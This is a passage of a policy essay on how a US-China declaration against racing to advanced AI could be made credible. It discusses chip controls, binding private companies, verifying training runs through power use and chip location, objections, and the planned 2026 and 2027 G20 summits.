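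Chip controls are harder to interpret. If Washington relaxed them, it would give up part of its lead and could not take the chips back, so this would be a sunk cost in Fearon's sense. It would also help China race faster if Beijing had signed in bad faith. Washington could reduce this danger by selling chips only to buyers who let inspectors check where the chips are and what they are used for. If Washington kept every control in place, it could still be sincere, since it might be guarding against Chinese cheating, but Beijing could not tell whether that was the reason or whether Washington was still trying to win. China's effort to make its own chips is ambiguous in the same way.

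Military plans would be better evidence, though rivals seldom see them. A plan to use AI to find the other side's submarines and disable its command systems would contradict a pledge not to seek decisive advantage, just as the leaked American plan to "prevail" contradicted Reagan's sentence in 1982. But governments can publish orders. The understanding Scott Bessent described, that humans will take part in military decisions, would be more credible if each defence ministry issued a directive with the same wording.

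### Whether the companies are bound

Reagan and Gorbachev controlled the arsenals they were talking about, but private companies train the most capable AI models, and an American president's signature on a political declaration would not legally bind them. To bind them, the US government would need a law, licences for large training runs, or conditions attached to government contracts. American companies also have reason to be careful about agreeing among themselves to slow down, because competition law restricts deals between rivals to limit output. The government could permit such an agreement.

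The best reply to this objection is that many of the people who would have to comply want the means to slow down, as the July letter on pacing showed, and that Anthropic expects to join a verified pause. In September Bessent rejected a pause: "We can't pause. You can't, because the Chinese won't pause" (quoted in Center for American Progress 2026). His reason is a belief about China, and a credible declaration would change that belief. If he sincerely thinks that the United States would pause if China did, he is describing an assurance game. The Center for American Progress, a liberal think tank, argues that the administration should at least explore pacing with Beijing.

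Beijing can instruct its companies more easily than Washington can, by informal order if necessary. That makes a Chinese promise easier to carry out, but also easier to withdraw without anyone outside China noticing. American laws would be slower to pass, but they would be harder to reverse and foreigners could read them.

### Checking large training runs

A training run for a leading model keeps many thousands of chips busy for weeks or months. The data centres that house them are large enough for satellites to photograph and use as much electricity as a town. *The AI Deal of the Century* therefore proposes that each side track the other's data centres by their power use and its advanced chips by their location. A trusted server can check roughly where a chip is by sending it a message and timing the reply. Signals cannot travel faster than light, so a reply that arrives within a thousandth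 of a second comes from a chip at most 150 kilometres away.

These methods can locate chips but cannot show what the chips are doing. A data centre running a model for customers looks much like one training a new model. Inspectors inside the building could learn more, because chips that train a model together exchange far more data than chips that serve separate customers. A developer could also save copies of its model during training, and inspectors could rerun a randomly chosen part of the training to check that it produces the declared result. They would need the model and its training data, or equipment that both sides trusted to run the check without revealing either. Neither the United States nor China has agreed to let the other do any of this.

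Anthropic let METR's staff in for eleven weeks, but they could not publish most of their best evidence. A Chinese inspector at an American laboratory would probably see less than they did, as would an American inspector at a laboratory in Hangzhou.

Verification will also get harder. If AI speeds up research by running many small experiments, a laboratory can make progress without any training run large enough for outsiders to notice. Inspectors will learn little from counting chips once better algorithms make enormous data centres unnecessary.

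A declaration does not need perfect inspection, however, because each government only has to be sure enough that its rival is holding back. A government might start out thinking that its rival is as likely to race as to hold back. If inspectors would catch a racer 29 per cent of the time and never accuse an innocent country, a clean report raises its confidence from 50 per cent to the 58 per cent it needs. If it starts at 30 per cent, the inspectors have to catch a racer 69 per cent of the time for a clean report to raise its confidence to 58 per cent. Weak inspection can persuade an undecided government, but it does little to reassure one that is convinced its rival is cheating.

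### A date for the next step

The nuclear declarations of 2022 and 2026 set no deadlines. A meeting date is easy to include, and it lets everyone see when a government has failed to attend. It also forces officials to prepare, since ministries seldom assign staff to a general statement that doesn't commit them to a meeting.

American and Chinese negotiators have been slow even with easy subjects. The two governments recognised the need for AI talks in November 2023, a year before they agreed at Lima on human control of nuclear weapons (Camp and Bachman, 2025, *Challenges and Opportunities for US-China Collaboration on Artificial Intelligence Governance*). In *China and America must get serious about AI Risk* (2026), Jake Sullivan calls the Lima agreement their first substantive joint statement on the security risks of AI, though he has a reason to rate it highly because he was Biden's national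 security adviser.

The governments could use the dialogue they announced in September, along with the incident channel, to prepare a declaration. Their published texts do not mention any agreement that the dialogue should produce.

### Objections

The leader and the follower would give up different things. The Council on Foreign Relations' *How Trump Should Approach AI Talks With China* reports that Chinese military strategists have described arms control as a "struggle" in which great powers protect their advantages, and have said that concessions contributed to the Soviet Union's decline. The article rates China's record of keeping its arms-control commitments as poor and argues that Beijing would treat any limit on its AI as arms control. It also says China never went through anything like the Cuban missile crisis, which taught American and Russian leaders to take such agreements seriously.

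Since a freeze would favour Washington and a slowdown by the leader alone would favour Beijing, the usual proposal is to move in stages, with the leader taking the larger step each time because its lead gives it more room to do so. Leaders in Washington would have to defend that at home, and Sobolik's *Winning the Competition, Not the Negotiation* (2026), written for the Ronald Reagan Institute, represents the Republicans who would object. The most promising steps protect the follower without helping it to overtake. In DigiChina's specialist forum *What Trump and Xi achieved in Beijing, and what they left unresolved*, Lizzi Lee writes that Chinese officials worry about American companies developing powerful hacking tools and keeping them from China, leaving Chinese networks exposed. In the same forum, Triolo suggests that Washington consider letting China share in the defensive uses of AI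 models with these capabilities. The United States would have to give something up, and doing so would increase Chinese confidence more than a promise would.

China has also endorsed international rules more often than its critics acknowledge. *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China* (2026), a collection by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, includes a 2023 initiative in which the foreign ministry supported talks at the United Nations on an institution to govern AI. But countries that are behind in a race have good reason to want rules for the leader, so Aumann's objection applies to these statements as much as to American ones.

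Some people doubt that any joint text is worth the effort. A July 2026 essay from the Carnegie Endowment argues that binding agreements "with real teeth" are probably impossible for now. It favors "AI safety in parallel", in which each country improves safety on its own while staying in contact. This approach requires no trust, and it would work well if the main danger is accidents. But if the danger is haste, two countries acting separately will each be afraid to slow down first.

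A false declaration could be worse than none. Officials might cite it as proof that they had dealt with the problem, and legislators might drop safety laws they would otherwise have passed. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) describes a similar pattern, in which every major government professes support for "responsible AI" while competition leads it to postpone or weaken constraints. Rendall and colleagues compare this to nuclear deterrence, whose success so far has led states to act as if it will never fail. A government that believed its rival and stopped racing while the rival continued would be harmed most.

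One way to make a declaration about AI more credible is to give it an end date, so that it lapses unless the signers renew it after reviewing what each has done. Leaders would then have to refuse publicly or sign again with that evidence in front of them. The text could also state that it does not replace national safety laws. These precautions would reduce complacency among officials, though probably less among voters, who would remember the leaders' handshake. If one side signed in bad faith, the danger to the other would be smaller than it is in theory, since neither Washington nor Beijing seems likely to stop its laboratories because of a declaration alone.

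### Doral and Manchester

Trump and Xi agreed in September to meet again at the December 2026 G20 summit, which Trump is hosting in Doral, Florida, according to Wu's Associated Press report, *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026). It will be their fourth meeting this year, so they can settle what their officials cannot. Camp and Bachman, writing for the US government's Sandia laboratories, thought such a summit could be used to make symbolic announcements or prompt further talks.

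The leaders have little on AI to build on. At Shenzhen they agreed to set up "minimum guardrails" for AI safety, according to BigGo Finance. Their trade truce expires in January, and they are also bargaining over tariffs, farm products and oil shipments, all of which have firmer deadlines than AI. At Doral they could conceivably agree on a sentence about superintelligence that sets a date for talks, even though Trump rejects binding international limits, because the sentence would limit nothing by itself. Neither government has announced a plan for such a statement.

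Britain takes over the G20 presidency in 2027, and its prime minister, Andy Burnham, wants to use it for a "Manchester Compact" on AI. In September he offered Britain as an "honest broker" (Stanciuc, 2026, *Andy Burnham seeks global AI deal via UK G20 presidency*). He also said that governments, not technology companies, should take the biggest decisions about AI (Koopman, 2026, *UK to champion global AI rulebook during G20 presidency*). The compact he set out on 30 November covers human intervention, incident reporting and independent safety checks (EconoTimes, 2026, *UK PM Burnham Puts Human Control of AI at Center*). Burnham said that a tipping point was near, and expressed worry about technology outpacing human oversight (IBTimes UK, 2026, *Andy Burnham Calls for Global AI Safeguards as Risks Near 'Tipping Point'*).

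The proposed compact has no clause on racing, but it includes the independent checks that a declaration about racing would lack. Its shared method of reporting incidents would also give governments practice at disclosing embarrassing information to each other. But Washington has asked the G20 not to govern AI, and Britain's own position weakens its case. On 2 December, Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026) reported that the government would seek international agreement before introducing its own AI law, despite pressure from Parliament. By Fearon's reasoning, a law binding companies in Britain first would show that Burnham was serious about an agreement, whereas other governments will notice that waiting requires no sacrifice from Britain.

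The Cabinet Office's *Manchester to host world leaders at the 2027 G20 Summit* (2026) sets the summit for 27 and 28 November 2027. If Trump and Xi issued a one-sentence declaration at Doral, their officials would have about eleven months to agree on a definition and a first inspection, and the other G20 leaders could ask them in Manchester what they had done.
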